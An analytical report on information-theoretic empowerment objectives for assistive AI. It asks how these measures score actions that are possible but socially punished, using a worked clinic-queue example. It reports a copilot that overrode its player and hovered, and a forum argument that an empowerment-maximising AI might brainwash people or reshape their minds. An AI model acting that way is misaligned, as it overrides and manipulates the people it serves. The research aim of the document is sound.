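# Human empowerment objectives for assistive AI and norm-violating actions

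## What do empowerment objectives measure, and what makes an action norm-violating?

An assistive AI system is a robot or program that works alongside a person and tries to help. Most designs have the system estimate what the person wants and then help bring it about. An assistant with an empowerment objective instead tries to widen the range of things the person could bring about, without estimating which of them the person wants, and leaves the choice to the person. "Empowerment" is a technical term from information theory, defined in bits. Other people punish many of the things a person could physically do, so a measure of what someone can bring about needs a rule for counting those actions.

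### Helping without guessing the goal

The usual formal model of help is the assistance game. A person and an assistant try to maximise a shared reward (a number that scores how well things are going), but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to work it out by watching. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) names two ways this can fail. The assistant may have a mistaken model of how people choose, or the person's real goal may be missing from its list of candidates. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds that people may not know their own goals, may pursue them badly, and may change their minds. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) also cites the worry that goals are non-identifiable, meaning that the same behaviour can fit several goals and more watching doesn't show which one is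 right.

A wrong guess about a person's goal can leave them worse off than no help at all. In a toy case from Du and colleagues, a robot operates several doors while a person heads for door C. The robot guesses B, and C stays shut. A robot that instead considers what the person could reach would open both B and C. It would not open A, because the person cannot fit through it, or D, because it leads to the same place as C.

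The same paper tests the idea in a small simulated grid. Heavy blocks hem in a simulated person, who moves greedily towards a goal square. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. With the person boxed in at the centre and only two candidate goals, one of them correct, goal inference succeeded in every trial and took 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when neither candidate was the true goal, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. The failures occurred because the assistant moved a block onto the true goal and the person stopped beside it and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, though it took 4.8 steps.

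Goal inference works better when the list of goals is short and correct, as Du and colleagues say. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a *goal-agnostic objective* (one that uses no estimate of what the person currently wants) is safer when the list is long or wrong. The grid also contains only one person, one assistant and some blocks, so nobody in it could object to anything the person does.

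### Bits, channels and reachable outcomes

Suppose one person works a light switch while another, in a different room, sees only the lamp. *Mutual information* is how much the observer learns, on average, about the switch's position by looking at the lamp. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the first person sets the switch by tossing a fair coin and the lamp always follows the switch, the mutual information is one bit. If the lamp flickers at random, it is zero. It is also zero if the wiring is perfect but the person always leaves the switch on, because the observer learns nothing new from the lamp.

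*Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the switch position could produce, so it does not depend on the owner's habits. A working switch has a capacity of one bit even if its owner never touches it.

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, carried this over from communication lines to agents, meaning animals, people or machines that sense and act. They treated the agent's action as the signal sent and the later reading of its sensors as the signal received. Write A for the action, S for the later reading and H for uncertainty in bits. Then

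I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

is the mutual information: the uncertainty about the reading, less whatever uncertainty remains once the action is known. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel,

E = max I(A; S),

where the maximum runs over every possible probability distribution on the agent's actions. An agent whose actions make no difference to anything it perceives has an empowerment of zero.

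One action is often too short a span to show much. A companion paper of the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, sets out the version over several steps. The agent picks a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and the sensor reading that counts is the one at the end:

Eₙ = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

In most of this work, the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so each sequence can be treated mathematically as a single action. Papers on assistance usually use the later state of the world instead of the sensor reading, so a person's empowerment is the channel capacity between their actions and later states of the world.

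The formula becomes very simple in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, give the derivation. Once the action is known there is no doubt about the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains to maximise. Uncertainty over N possible outcomes is greatest when all N are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N. The agent can always produce that even spread, by picking one action for each outcome and choosing among those actions with equal probability. Therefore

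E = log₂ N,

where N is the number of distinct outcomes within reach.

On an open grid, Klyubin and colleagues give an agent five actions: moving in one of four directions or staying put. In one step it can reach 5 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but many end in the same square. Empowerment here depends only on the number of different squares the agent can reach, which is 13, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

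Which outcomes count as distinct depends on what the description of the world records. In five steps the agent can reach 61 squares, which gives an empowerment of about 5.93 bits. If there is also a box that the agent can push, and the sensor registers the box's position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. If the sensor registers only the agent's own position, the box doesn't change empowerment. Likewise, an angry bystander can affect the score only through some difference in the states that the model records.

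Two features of the definition matter for actions that people avoid. First, the measure captures what an agent could do in principle and does not depend on the "meaning" of actions or states, which Klyubin and colleagues present as merits. The formula also has no term for cost. The first paper mentions the costs of actions only in an aside, as a possible further criterion for deciding whether to distinguish two actions with the same effect. Second, the definition takes a maximum, which Salge and colleagues point out assumes that whoever chooses the action is not bound by any existing pattern of behaviour, so a habit such as queueing does not affect the result.

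*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* departs from this second feature. Its objective, *effective empowerment*, is the information that a person's actions carry about later states under the policy (the rule for choosing actions in each situation) that the person actually follows. In the lamp example, this is mutual information calculated with the owner's habits included. The motive was largely practical, since an assistant can collect samples of what people do but not of everything they might do. The choice also matters for norms, because norms appear mostly in people's habits.

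### From an agent's own control to a person's

Klyubin and colleagues reasoned that an animal can die only once, which gives it little chance to learn from death, and proposed that evolution might have equipped animals with a general-purpose signal to guide their behaviour before then. Their examples were sugar around a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money in the bank for a person, all of which are useful for many purposes. They summarised the resulting behaviour as "everything else being equal, keep your options open," where the options are the agent's own.

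Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, had a robot look after a person's empowerment as well as its own. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to preserve itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani argue that a robot cannot apply such laws directly, because words like "harm" have no agreed meaning even among lawyers, let alone for a machine with quite different senses. They propose three channel capacities as rough stand-ins. The capacity from the robot's actions to the robot's sensors stands in for self-preservation. The capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors stands in partly for obedience, because it keeps the robot within the person's influence. The capacity from the person's actions to the person's own sensors stands in for safety. This last capacity is the person's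 empowerment, and the robot acts to raise it.

In one simulated example, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can safely block it with its body. When the person is near the beam, their empowerment is highest if the robot blocks it, because they can then walk through. Their empowerment is low if the robot is right beside them, where it gets in the way. If the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference. No one has told the robot that the person wants to cross, and the person may not want to.

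The approach is meant to give weight to *option value*, the worth of having outcomes within reach whether or not anyone chooses them. Salge and Polani illustrate this with a cliff. An agent might prefer a spot that gives it the option of jumping off, yet never jump, because the fall would leave it broken or facing a long climb back. A person's empowerment can likewise include actions that the person would be mad to take.

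Salge and Polani offer proofs of principle in simple simulations and do not claim to give a complete account of ethical behaviour. The robot needs a workable model of what the person can do and perceive, and its behaviour depends heavily on how many steps it looks ahead. A robot with a short horizon will protect immediate freedom even where a restriction would be better in the long run. They compare this trade-off with human lawmaking, which restricts what people may do now to prevent long-term damage. They also see it as an advantage that the robot needs no explicit, verbalised understanding of human language and conventions. That seems right for a robot blocking lasers, but the advantage is less clear in a waiting room, where convention determines most of what people do.

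### Norms, sanctions and actions not taken

The chimpanzee example already involves something like convention. A low-ranking chimpanzee has much the same body as a high-ranking one, so its choices are presumably narrower because of how the others would respond. In human groups, much of that response follows rules.

The most influential philosophical account of such rules is Cristina Bicchieri's. *The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006) holds that a social norm exists when enough people believe that a rule exists and applies to a given kind of situation, and expect enough others to follow it. People prefer to conform if they have both *empirical expectations*, which are beliefs about what others will do, and *normative expectations*, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. A *social norm* is therefore a rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow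 it and to disapprove of breaches. For example, someone who waits in line because everybody does, and because everybody thinks one should, may well stop waiting when others start pushing ahead. Brushing one's teeth is just as regular a habit but isn't a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever they expected of others.

A *sanction* is a negative consequence of breaking a rule or norm. Legal rules carry formal sanctions. For informal norms, Bicchieri lists sanctions ranging from gossip to open censure, ostracism and dishonour, and people who have internalized a norm also feel guilt and remorse when they break it. Scholars disagree about how much norms depend on sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as regularities that social sanctions and pressure maintain, whereas Bicchieri holds that some norms go unenforced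 and that shame and guilt only reinforce conformity based on expectations. Both views allow for a *norm-violating action*, which is physically possible for the person but breaks a social norm and exposes them to sanction.

That definition includes physical possibility because norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) puts it, concern actions over which people have control. No one needs a rule against walking through walls, for example, because no one can do it. A purely physical model of a person will therefore include the actions that norms forbid among that person's options.

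Such a model leaves out only one of four kinds of action that people don't take. Consider a patient at a clinic. She does not walk through the wall into the doctor's office, because that is impossible. She does not forge a prescription, because it is illegal and a court might punish her. She does not shove past the people ahead of her, which is legal but would make them furious and leave her ashamed. And she does not go home, though nobody would mind, because she came about a bad cough and doesn't want to leave. These cases differ in what would have to change before she acted: the building, the law, other people's attitudes (or her own scruples), or what she wants. The categories overlap. Theft is both illegal and disgraceful, and a scruple can be hard to distinguish from a lack of desire. Here, guilt at breaking a rule counts as a sanction, but a preference she would have even without the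 rule does not.

Behaviour alone does not show which reason applies. Bicchieri points out that when a prohibition is in force, we mostly don't see the forbidden behaviour, and we can't tell whether a norm explains its absence without examining people's beliefs and expectations. Norms also affect behaviour that breaks no rule. She cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and so create a debt. An observer who didn't know about the debt might wrongly infer that the Ik preferred to work at night.

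Goal-agnostic objectives deliberately count actions a person does not currently want to take, because she may want to take them later. A patient who does not want to go home now may change her mind, and then she will be glad that the door was open. Without further justification, this argument does not extend to actions that carry a sanction. The patient may already want very much to be at the front of the queue, but the sanction for jumping it stops her, and changing her mind about the goal would not reduce that sanction.

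### A patient in a queue

A stripped-down version of the clinic makes the issue easier to handle. It is a constructed example and comes from none of the papers above. A patient standing in the queue has four actions, each with its own certain outcome:

- wait, and see the doctor in turn;
- rebook, and have an appointment on another day;
- leave, and go home without seeing anyone;
- push to the front, and see the doctor at once, at the cost of the other patients' anger and a rebuke from the desk.

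The fourth action, pushing into the queue, is physically possible and legal. It breaks a norm because the people in the queue expect one another to wait and think everyone ought to, and it is certain to be punished.

The patient's *nominal control* is the range of outcomes she could reach if sanctions and scruples were ignored. Here that range includes all four outcomes, so measured by their number alone it is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Her *sanction-adjusted control* is the range she can reach once we account for sanctions. How much smaller this range is, if at all, depends on how severe the punishment is and how the calculation includes it. A *norm-blind objective* counts pushing to the front the same way as waiting.

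Such an objective might go wrong in two ways. Its score might misstate how much control the patient has by including the front of the queue, and it might misdirect the assistant's help towards acts for which other people will penalise her. The first problem can occur without the second. If pushing in is equally open to the patient whatever the assistant does, the plain count may overstate her control and still rank the assistant's choices correctly. The second problem may arise when the assistant can affect that option, for example by clearing a path to the desk or by keeping a rebooking slot open instead.

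## How do empowerment measures count an action that is possible but punished?

### Channel capacity

The patient in the queue has four actions with four different and certain outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a turnstile stopped her from pushing to the front, she would have three outcomes left and her empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Being able to push in therefore adds about 0.415 bits to her empowerment. Being able to rebook adds the same amount, although nobody minds rebooking.

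The severity of the punishment is not part of this calculation. Her empowerment is 2 bits whether the other patients mutter or throw her into the street, as long as an observer could tell her situation after pushing in from her situation after waiting, rebooking or leaving.

Gaining an action can never lower a person's capacity, because capacity is defined as a maximum over every way of choosing actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, specify that the channel, meaning the probability of each outcome given each action, stays fixed. Suppose a person can choose from a set of actions A, with capacity C, and then gains a further action b. She can still choose among the actions in A exactly as before by giving b a probability of zero, which yields the same mutual information. The maximum over the larger set is therefore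 at least C. The proof uses no fact about b, so it holds even if b brings a fine, a beating or years of guilt.

The size of the increase is also easy to find when b leads to outcomes that no other action produces. By a standard result on combining channels with separate outputs, the new capacity is

log₂(2ᶜ + 1).

For the patient, C is log₂ 3 before the turnstile opens, so 2ᶜ is 3 and the new capacity is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The formula does not require the outcome of b to be certain. Suppose that pushing in gets the patient to the doctor half the time and gets her marched out by a porter the other half. She cannot control which happens, but either outcome reveals that she pushed in, so her score is still 2 bits.

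A punishment can even raise the empowerment score. Suppose the model records only whether the patient sees the doctor today, holds a later appointment or has gone home. Waiting and pushing in then count as the same outcome, and her capacity is log₂ 3 bits. If the model also records whether the other patients are angry, her capacity rises by 0.415 bits to 2 bits, because their anger distinguishes pushing in from waiting.

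*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives a harmless example of how a new effective action raises the score. The paper reports the three-step empowerment of a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi can always attempt a pick-up, but this has an effect only if a passenger is there. Empowerment is higher at the square where a passenger is waiting, and up to two squares away, because the taxi has an additional way of changing the world. Jung and colleagues consider this an advantage of the measure, since it identifies important squares without any reward. The same calculation would also give a higher score to a square from which the driver could run someone over.

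The proof assumes that the old actions keep their old consequences. If patients began to guard their places because pushing in had become possible, waiting might have different results and the comparison would fail. The proof also covers only the moment of choice. A punishment that removes later options, such as a ban from the clinic, can lower the score of the situations that follow. Calculating the score over more steps does not lower it at the moment of choice, though, because every sequence of actions that leaves out b is still available. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. The same holds there, because the person can still avoid b whatever happens.

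Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the maximising behaviour is a device for scoring a state, not a model of what the person will do. Salge and colleagues defend counting unused options by pointing out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. But unlike someone who uses a corkscrew, the patient is punished if she uses her option of pushing in.

### The spread of outcomes under random actions

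Calculating a capacity is slow because it means searching over all the ways of choosing actions. Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn while a person was using it, so they looked at what happens when the person acts at random.

In their grid of heavy blocks, the assistant simulated 1,000 random action sequences and took the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the blocks and the person. If the same procedure were used at the clinic, the simulated patient would push in on about a quarter of her visits, as often as she took each other action. All four outcomes would almost certainly occur in 1,000 visits, so the score would again be 2 bits.

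Counting fails when positions vary continuously, because hardly any two simulations end in exactly the same place. For that case, Du and colleagues replace the count with the variance of the end states, a measure of how widely they are spread. They add it to the assistant's reward:

R = R_original + c × (the person's estimated empowerment),

where c sets the weight of the empowerment term. R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions. A designer could put a penalty for breaking norms there, but the spread itself would be the same.

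Variance has to be calculated from numbers, so the score now depends on how the model represents each outcome. One neutral choice is to give every outcome its own coordinate, equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if not. The variances of the coordinates, which are not in bits, then add up to 0.75 with four equally likely outcomes and 0.667 with three. As with capacity, removing rebooking has the same effect as removing pushing in.

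When the variance is computed over physical positions, adding a forbidden action can raise or lower the score. Suppose the model records only how far the patient ends up from the street door: 0 metres if she leaves, 12 if she waits and 14 if she rebooks at a side counter. The variance is 38.2. If she can also push in and reach a desk 20 metres from the door, the variance rises to 52.8. If that desk is only 10 metres from the door, the variance falls to 29. The score can fall because the proof for capacity does not carry over to this proxy. Whether it rises or falls here depends on where the desk is, since the queue is equally angry in both cases.

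Random choice also gives more weight to outcomes that a person can reach in many ways. If the model lists seven ways to push in and one way to do each of the other things, a patient who chooses at random pushes in on 70% of visits. Her capacity is still 2 bits, because there are still four outcomes.

### What the experiments with random actions tested

Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals for each starting arrangement of their grid. Besides the arrangement with the person boxed in at the centre, they tested one in which two blocks trapped the person in a corner. In the corner arrangement, the assistant that counted end states succeeded in every trial, taking 5.24 steps on average. The variance proxy succeeded in 99% of trials and took 8.79 steps. An assistant given the goal needed 4.1. The proxy occasionally failed because its rough estimate led the assistant to put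 a block on the goal. Throughout, the assistant assumed that the person could move into any adjacent free square. This assumption considers only what is physically possible, and it is correct in this grid because there are no onlookers to punish a move.

The more demanding test used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The player shared control with a software copilot that received the player's last 20 inputs but not the location of the landing site. At each moment, the program simulated 10 random sequences of thruster commands and added the variance of the lander's final positions, multiplied by 0.001, to the copilot's reward.

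The first tests used simulated players. A "noisy" player that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of games alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with a copilot that received the empowerment bonus. For a "laggy" player that tended to repeat its previous action, the bonus made no real difference (37.3% with it, 38.4% without).

Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each practised for 25 games and played 50 with each copilot. The order varied between participants, who did not know how the copilots differed. The average success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first successful use of the idea behind empowerment to assist real people.

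The survey results were weaker. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 without it, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. The only clear difference was that participants thought the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. Their comments suggested that it steadied the lander but reduced their own control of the side thrusters. When the empowerment term had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without ever landing.

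The closest thing to a punishment in the game was losing points for a crash. This penalty was part of the ordinary reward, but the empowerment bonus depended only on the lander's positions. A crash was also a failure rather than a norm violation, because nobody disapproved of it.

### Information under the person's own habits

In full, the effective empowerment of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is

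𝓔 = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ],

where aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the current state and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to distant times. Both the expectation E and the mutual information use the actual policies of the person and the assistant. In the clinic there is only one decision, and its outcome lasts, so the sum reduces to the mutual information between that decision and its outcome. Because each action has its own certain outcome, this equals the uncertainty about what the patient will do.

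Suppose she pushes in on 1% of visits and divides the other 99% evenly among waiting, rebooking and leaving. Her effective empowerment is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 3 × 0.33 log₂ 0.33 ≈ 1.650 bits.

It would be 1.585 bits if she never pushed in, and 2 bits if she pushed in as often as she did anything else. Pushing in therefore counts for less when sanctions make it rare, though not in proportion to its frequency. At a rate of 1%, it adds about 16% of the 0.415 bits that it would add at a rate of 25%.

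The proof for capacity fails here too, because a new action can change a person's habits. If a patient who used to choose evenly among three actions starts pushing in on 90% of visits, her score falls from 1.585 to 0.627 bits because she has become more predictable. It would fall just as far if she started going home on 90% of visits instead.

The main weakness of effective empowerment as a treatment of norms is that it discounts rare actions regardless of why they are rare. A patient who waits on 97% of visits and does each of the other three things on 1% has 0.242 bits of effective empowerment. Going home and pushing in count equally, even though she avoids the first because she wants to see a doctor and the second because people would be furious. An assistant using this measure would give almost no weight to her freedom to leave, which it ought to value.

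The literature sometimes conflates capacity with effective empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adopts effective empowerment and illustrates it with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The paper claims that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment because it could reach the states outside, "even if it does not choose to do so." This is true of capacity, but under the definition above, a key that its owner never uses adds nothing to effective empowerment.

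*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a similar slip. Its geometric account of the objective equates mutual information with the distance between the person's average outcome and the outcome furthest from it. This is correct if the person chooses actions in the capacity-maximising way, but for other policies mutual information is the *average* distance, weighted by how often the person takes each action. For the patient who pushes in on 1% of visits, the average is 1.650 bits, while the distance to the outcome of pushing in is 6.64 bits. If the geometric account were right, the rarest transgression would determine the score. The formula for 𝓔, which the training procedure follows, does not have this consequence.

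The procedure learns to predict later states both with and without the person's latest action as an input. The more the action improves the prediction, the larger the assistant's reward. An action that never occurs in the samples cannot improve any prediction, so a perfectly enforced norm removes the forbidden action from the score.

### The link to reward

An assistant that raises this score does not necessarily give people more of what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a theorem to connect the two. If γ is close enough to 1, then

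√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) J.

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and J is the reward a person collects over time, averaged over the many reward functions they might have. The theorem assumes a *Boltzmann-rational* person, who takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the long-run reward expected after that action. The number β describes how reliably the person chooses well. They act at random when β is zero and nearly always take the best action when it is large. Rearranging the theorem gives J ≥ (e/β)√𝓔, so higher effective empowerment raises the lower bound on average reward. The actual average may be well above this bound, so it need not rise when the bound does.

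The proof assumes that the horizon is long enough, and that every state remains reachable, for today's action to have no lasting direct effect on where the person ends up. The action still carries information about the distant future because it reveals something about what the person wants, which will continue to shape their behaviour. Effective empowerment is therefore no greater than the information that a person's actions carry about their reward function. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions can reveal much about their reward only if some actions are worth much more to them than others, and this gives an upper bound on the information in terms of J.

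In the theorem's setting, then, the relevant quantity is how clearly people's behaviour shows what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a closely related quantity, *goal revelation*, which is the information that the course of events carries about a person's goal. They prove that it can be as high as possible even when the person attains no goal. For example, if someone rewires a control panel so that every button produces the wrong result, an observer who knows the wiring can still work out what the user wanted. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem's setting because the user is assumed to be Boltzmann-rational, and so already knows what the rewired buttons do and presses a different one.

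The theorem also assumes that the possible reward functions are evenly distributed, so that a person is equally likely to want any state of the world. The paper notes that for other distributions, the argument needs a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want.

These assumptions matter a great deal once there are sanctions. In the theorem, only states of the world have rewards. The model might record the sanction as part of the state, so that "seen at once, with everyone angry" is a state with its own reward. The even spread then makes this state as likely as any other to be someone's favourite. Hardly any real patient would like it, and the theorem needs the correction term for a distribution that reflects this.

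The other possibility is that the reward leaves the sanction out, either because the model does not record other people's anger or because the sanction is guilt, which is hard to observe. Suppose first that the patient takes the sanction into account when she acts. She would love to be seen at once, yet she waits. Her behaviour is not Boltzmann-rational for the reward in the model, and the theorem does not apply to her. Now suppose that she acts as if there were no sanction. The theorem applies, but the floor is under her reward before punishment. What she is left with is guaranteed only to be at least

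(e/β)√𝓔 − the expected cost of her sanctions,

with both terms on the same scale. An assistant could raise 𝓔 while breaches became more common and their cost grew faster than the floor. The theorem would remain true, and the patient could be worse off.

Sanctions can lower effective empowerment without appearing in the assistant's objective, provided that they change how people behave. Suppose β is 5 and a patient is equally likely to want any of the four outcomes. The outcome she wants is worth 1 to her and the others are worth 0. Without a sanction, patients who want to go to the front push in 98% of the time, and the effective empowerment across all patients is 2 bits. If pushing in also carries a penalty of 1.5, those patients push in less than 3% of the time, and the effective empowerment falls to about 1.632 bits. The theorem does not cover the case with the penalty, because a penalty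 that everyone dislikes makes the spread of rewards uneven.

### Simulated cooks and real programmers

The experiments in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used only simulated people. The researchers used a harder version of the grid from Du and colleagues, with up to ten blocks. With two blocks, the older method learned faster and eventually did about as well as the new one. With more blocks, the new method earned clearly higher rewards, and the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

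They then tested the assistant in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game, with an artificial player trained by imitation standing in for the human cook. In a cramped kitchen, the new assistant scored 91.3 on average, against 69.3 for a random assistant, 39.2 for one that inferred the cook's reward and 5.1 for the older empowerment method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it scored 8.4 against 6.0 for the random assistant. There, it learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. This looks like deference, and it fits the objective, which rewards making the cook's actions matter. But the simulated cook could not resent an assistant that failed to defer. The paper lists the lack of real human participants as a limitation.

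Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests code, and tested it with real users. A language model estimates how predictable each stretch of text is in programs that people have already written. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch that is still predictable and then stop, so that the programmer makes the real decisions. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. When a language model stood in for the programmer, it solved on average 192% more hard coding problems with this assistant than with one trained in the ordinary way on examples.

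This is better evidence that the approach is useful than any result from a grid. It has little bearing on norms, because the person could only accept a suggestion, reject it, type something or finish.

### The scores compared

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity doesn't account for people's limited rationality or whether they can attain goals. Their measure starts from goal-attainment capability, which is the discounted probability, under a model of how people behave, that a person with a given goal would reach it. They raise this probability to a power (they suggest squaring it) for each possible goal, add up the results and take the logarithm. If the goals are the patient's four outcomes and the short delay is ignored, she has 2 bits when the model predicts that she would push in if she wanted to be first, and 1.585 bits when it predicts that she would be too ashamed.

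Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step choice like this one, a version of their measure without the squaring is never below channel capacity when the person is fully rational, which they define as taking whichever action is most likely to attain the goal. So a fully rational patient who wants to be first will push in, whatever the punishment. The guarantee does not hold for less rational people, and here that includes the patient held back by shame.

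The table applies each formula to the clinic. The figures were calculated for this report and do not appear in any of the papers.

| Measure | Pushing in possible | Pushing in impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 2.000 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Du and colleagues, count of end states under random actions | 2.000 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Du and colleagues, variance of end states, one coordinate per outcome | 0.750 | 0.667 |
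| Effective empowerment, patient pushes in on 1% of visits and otherwise chooses evenly | 1.650 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Effective empowerment, patient waits on 97% of visits and does each other thing on 1% | 0.242 bits | 0.161 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham, model predicts that she would push in if she wanted to be first | 2.000 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham, model predicts that she never would | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits |

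In the fifth row, the patient waits on the visits when she would otherwise have pushed in.

In the experiments described here, no participant, real or simulated, had an option that other people would have punished. The grids contained blocks, the lander could crash, the simulated cook could only cook, and the programmers could reject a suggestion. The results therefore show that these objectives can help someone whose obstacles are physical or technical, but not whether they help when the obstacle is other people's disapproval.

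## When does a later punishment lower the score?

The calculations above stop as soon as the patient has acted, so they leave out what happens to her afterwards. People who push in are often punished later, when the receptionist remembers them or the neighbours hear about it. This suggests a defence of plain empowerment. A sanction reduces the offender's future options, so a calculation that runs far enough ahead already includes it, and nobody would need to tell the assistant which actions are forbidden.

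### The argument for a long horizon

Jacob Cannell (2022) defends a general version of this view in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on an internet forum. People with very different long-term goals need many of the same things to reach them, such as health, money, knowledge and influence. An AI that widened a person's options far into the future would therefore serve nearly any goal she might turn out to have. Cannell also argues that the drives for social status and influence follow from empowerment, because much of anyone's ability to shape the future depends on other people. The essay is about advanced AI in general and does not discuss queues, but the argument extends easily to them. Someone who needs other people's goodwill has a reason to keep it, and an assistant that maximised her long-run options would have the same reason.

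The argument depends on giving the distant future a lot of weight. Cannell claims that as the discount factor γ approaches 1, the plan that gives a person the most power over time becomes nearly the same as the plan that best serves her values, for a wide class of values. He grants that the two differ in the short term, since an assistant that maximised only her empowerment would never let her spend $100 on a nice meal. He would use learned human values to cover such cases. When a reader brought up the *Lunar Lander* copilot that hovered without landing, he replied that hovering maximises only short-sighted empowerment. Over a long horizon, the best plan would be to land safely if fuel were limited, a crash meant death and the pilot could live on for years after touching down.

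*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives some mathematical support for part of this. It proves that in worlds with a finite number of states, a state's empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a goal that the agent learns only later. The proof assumes that no goal is systematically more likely than another. The paper also shows that without this assumption, a highly empowered state may offer no ability to adapt at all. The assumption is a poor fit for a world with sanctions, because almost everyone would rather not be shunned.

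A reader's comment below Cannell's essay raises a different problem, about time bounds. Suppose an AI spends Monday gathering resources and on Tuesday gives them to a person to use for the rest of her life. Now suppose it instead spends Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that she gathers more resources herself from Tuesday onwards. The first is good and the second is bad, but her later options grow in both cases, and the commenter could not see how the formula would distinguish them. Cannell answered that an AI cleverer than people would do better to produce the wealth itself. This may be true, but it is a prediction about which method works better, and the formula would favour brainwashing wherever that took less effort. Cannell accepts in the essay that such an AI would probably try to influence people towards greater empowerment, and eventually to change some aspects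 of their minds, but thinks the changes would probably be in people's long-term interest.

### Two visits to the clinic

A two-visit version of the patient example tests the defence. The patient has her usual four actions on each visit, but if she pushes in on the first, the clinic bans her and she can only stay at home at the time of the second. The model records both visits, so each different history is a different outcome. Neither this example nor the calculations from it come from the published works.

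If the clinic punished nobody, she would have 4 × 4 = 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits. With the ban, each of the three permitted actions on the first visit leads to four possibilities on the second, and pushing in leads to one, so she has 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 outcomes, or 3.70 bits. If a turnstile prevented her from pushing in on either visit, she would have 3 × 3 = 9 outcomes, or 3.17 bits.

The defence is therefore right that a later punishment lowers the score, here by 0.30 bits. But the patient still scores 0.53 bits more than she would if she could not push in. Nine of her 13 outcomes involve no offence. In three more, she behaves on the first visit and pushes in on the second, and the calculation ends before anyone can punish her. The last outcome is the ban, which counts as one outcome however harsh it is.

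Running the calculation over more visits partly supports the defence. With n visits and a permanent ban, she has (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/2 outcomes, against 3ⁿ if she can never push in. The gap is 0.415 bits for one visit and 0.530 for two, and never exceeds log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits. Without the ban, the gap would grow by 0.415 bits with every visit and reach 4.15 bits after ten. So over a long horizon, the ban removes most of the credit that the forbidden action would otherwise get, but does not make the credit negative.

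The defence is strongest when the ban takes effect at once and the model records only that the clinic has banned her, not when it did so or what she did before. All offences then lead to the same outcome. Over two visits she has 10 outcomes, or 3.32 bits. Over five visits she has 244 outcomes with the forbidden action available and 243 without it, a difference of 0.006 bits. The forbidden action then adds almost nothing to her score, but it still doesn't lower it.

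Jung and colleagues report the same pattern in a small example with three states, one of which is a trap where no action makes any difference. Many action sequences from one of the other states end in the trap. The agent's effective number of options from that state is 2 whether the calculation covers one step or five, because the maximum gives no weight to sequences that only duplicate each other's outcome. If the agent instead chooses all sequences equally often, the number falls from 2 to 1.14 over five steps. Jung and colleagues count this in favour of capacity, which still reflects the two distinct choices.

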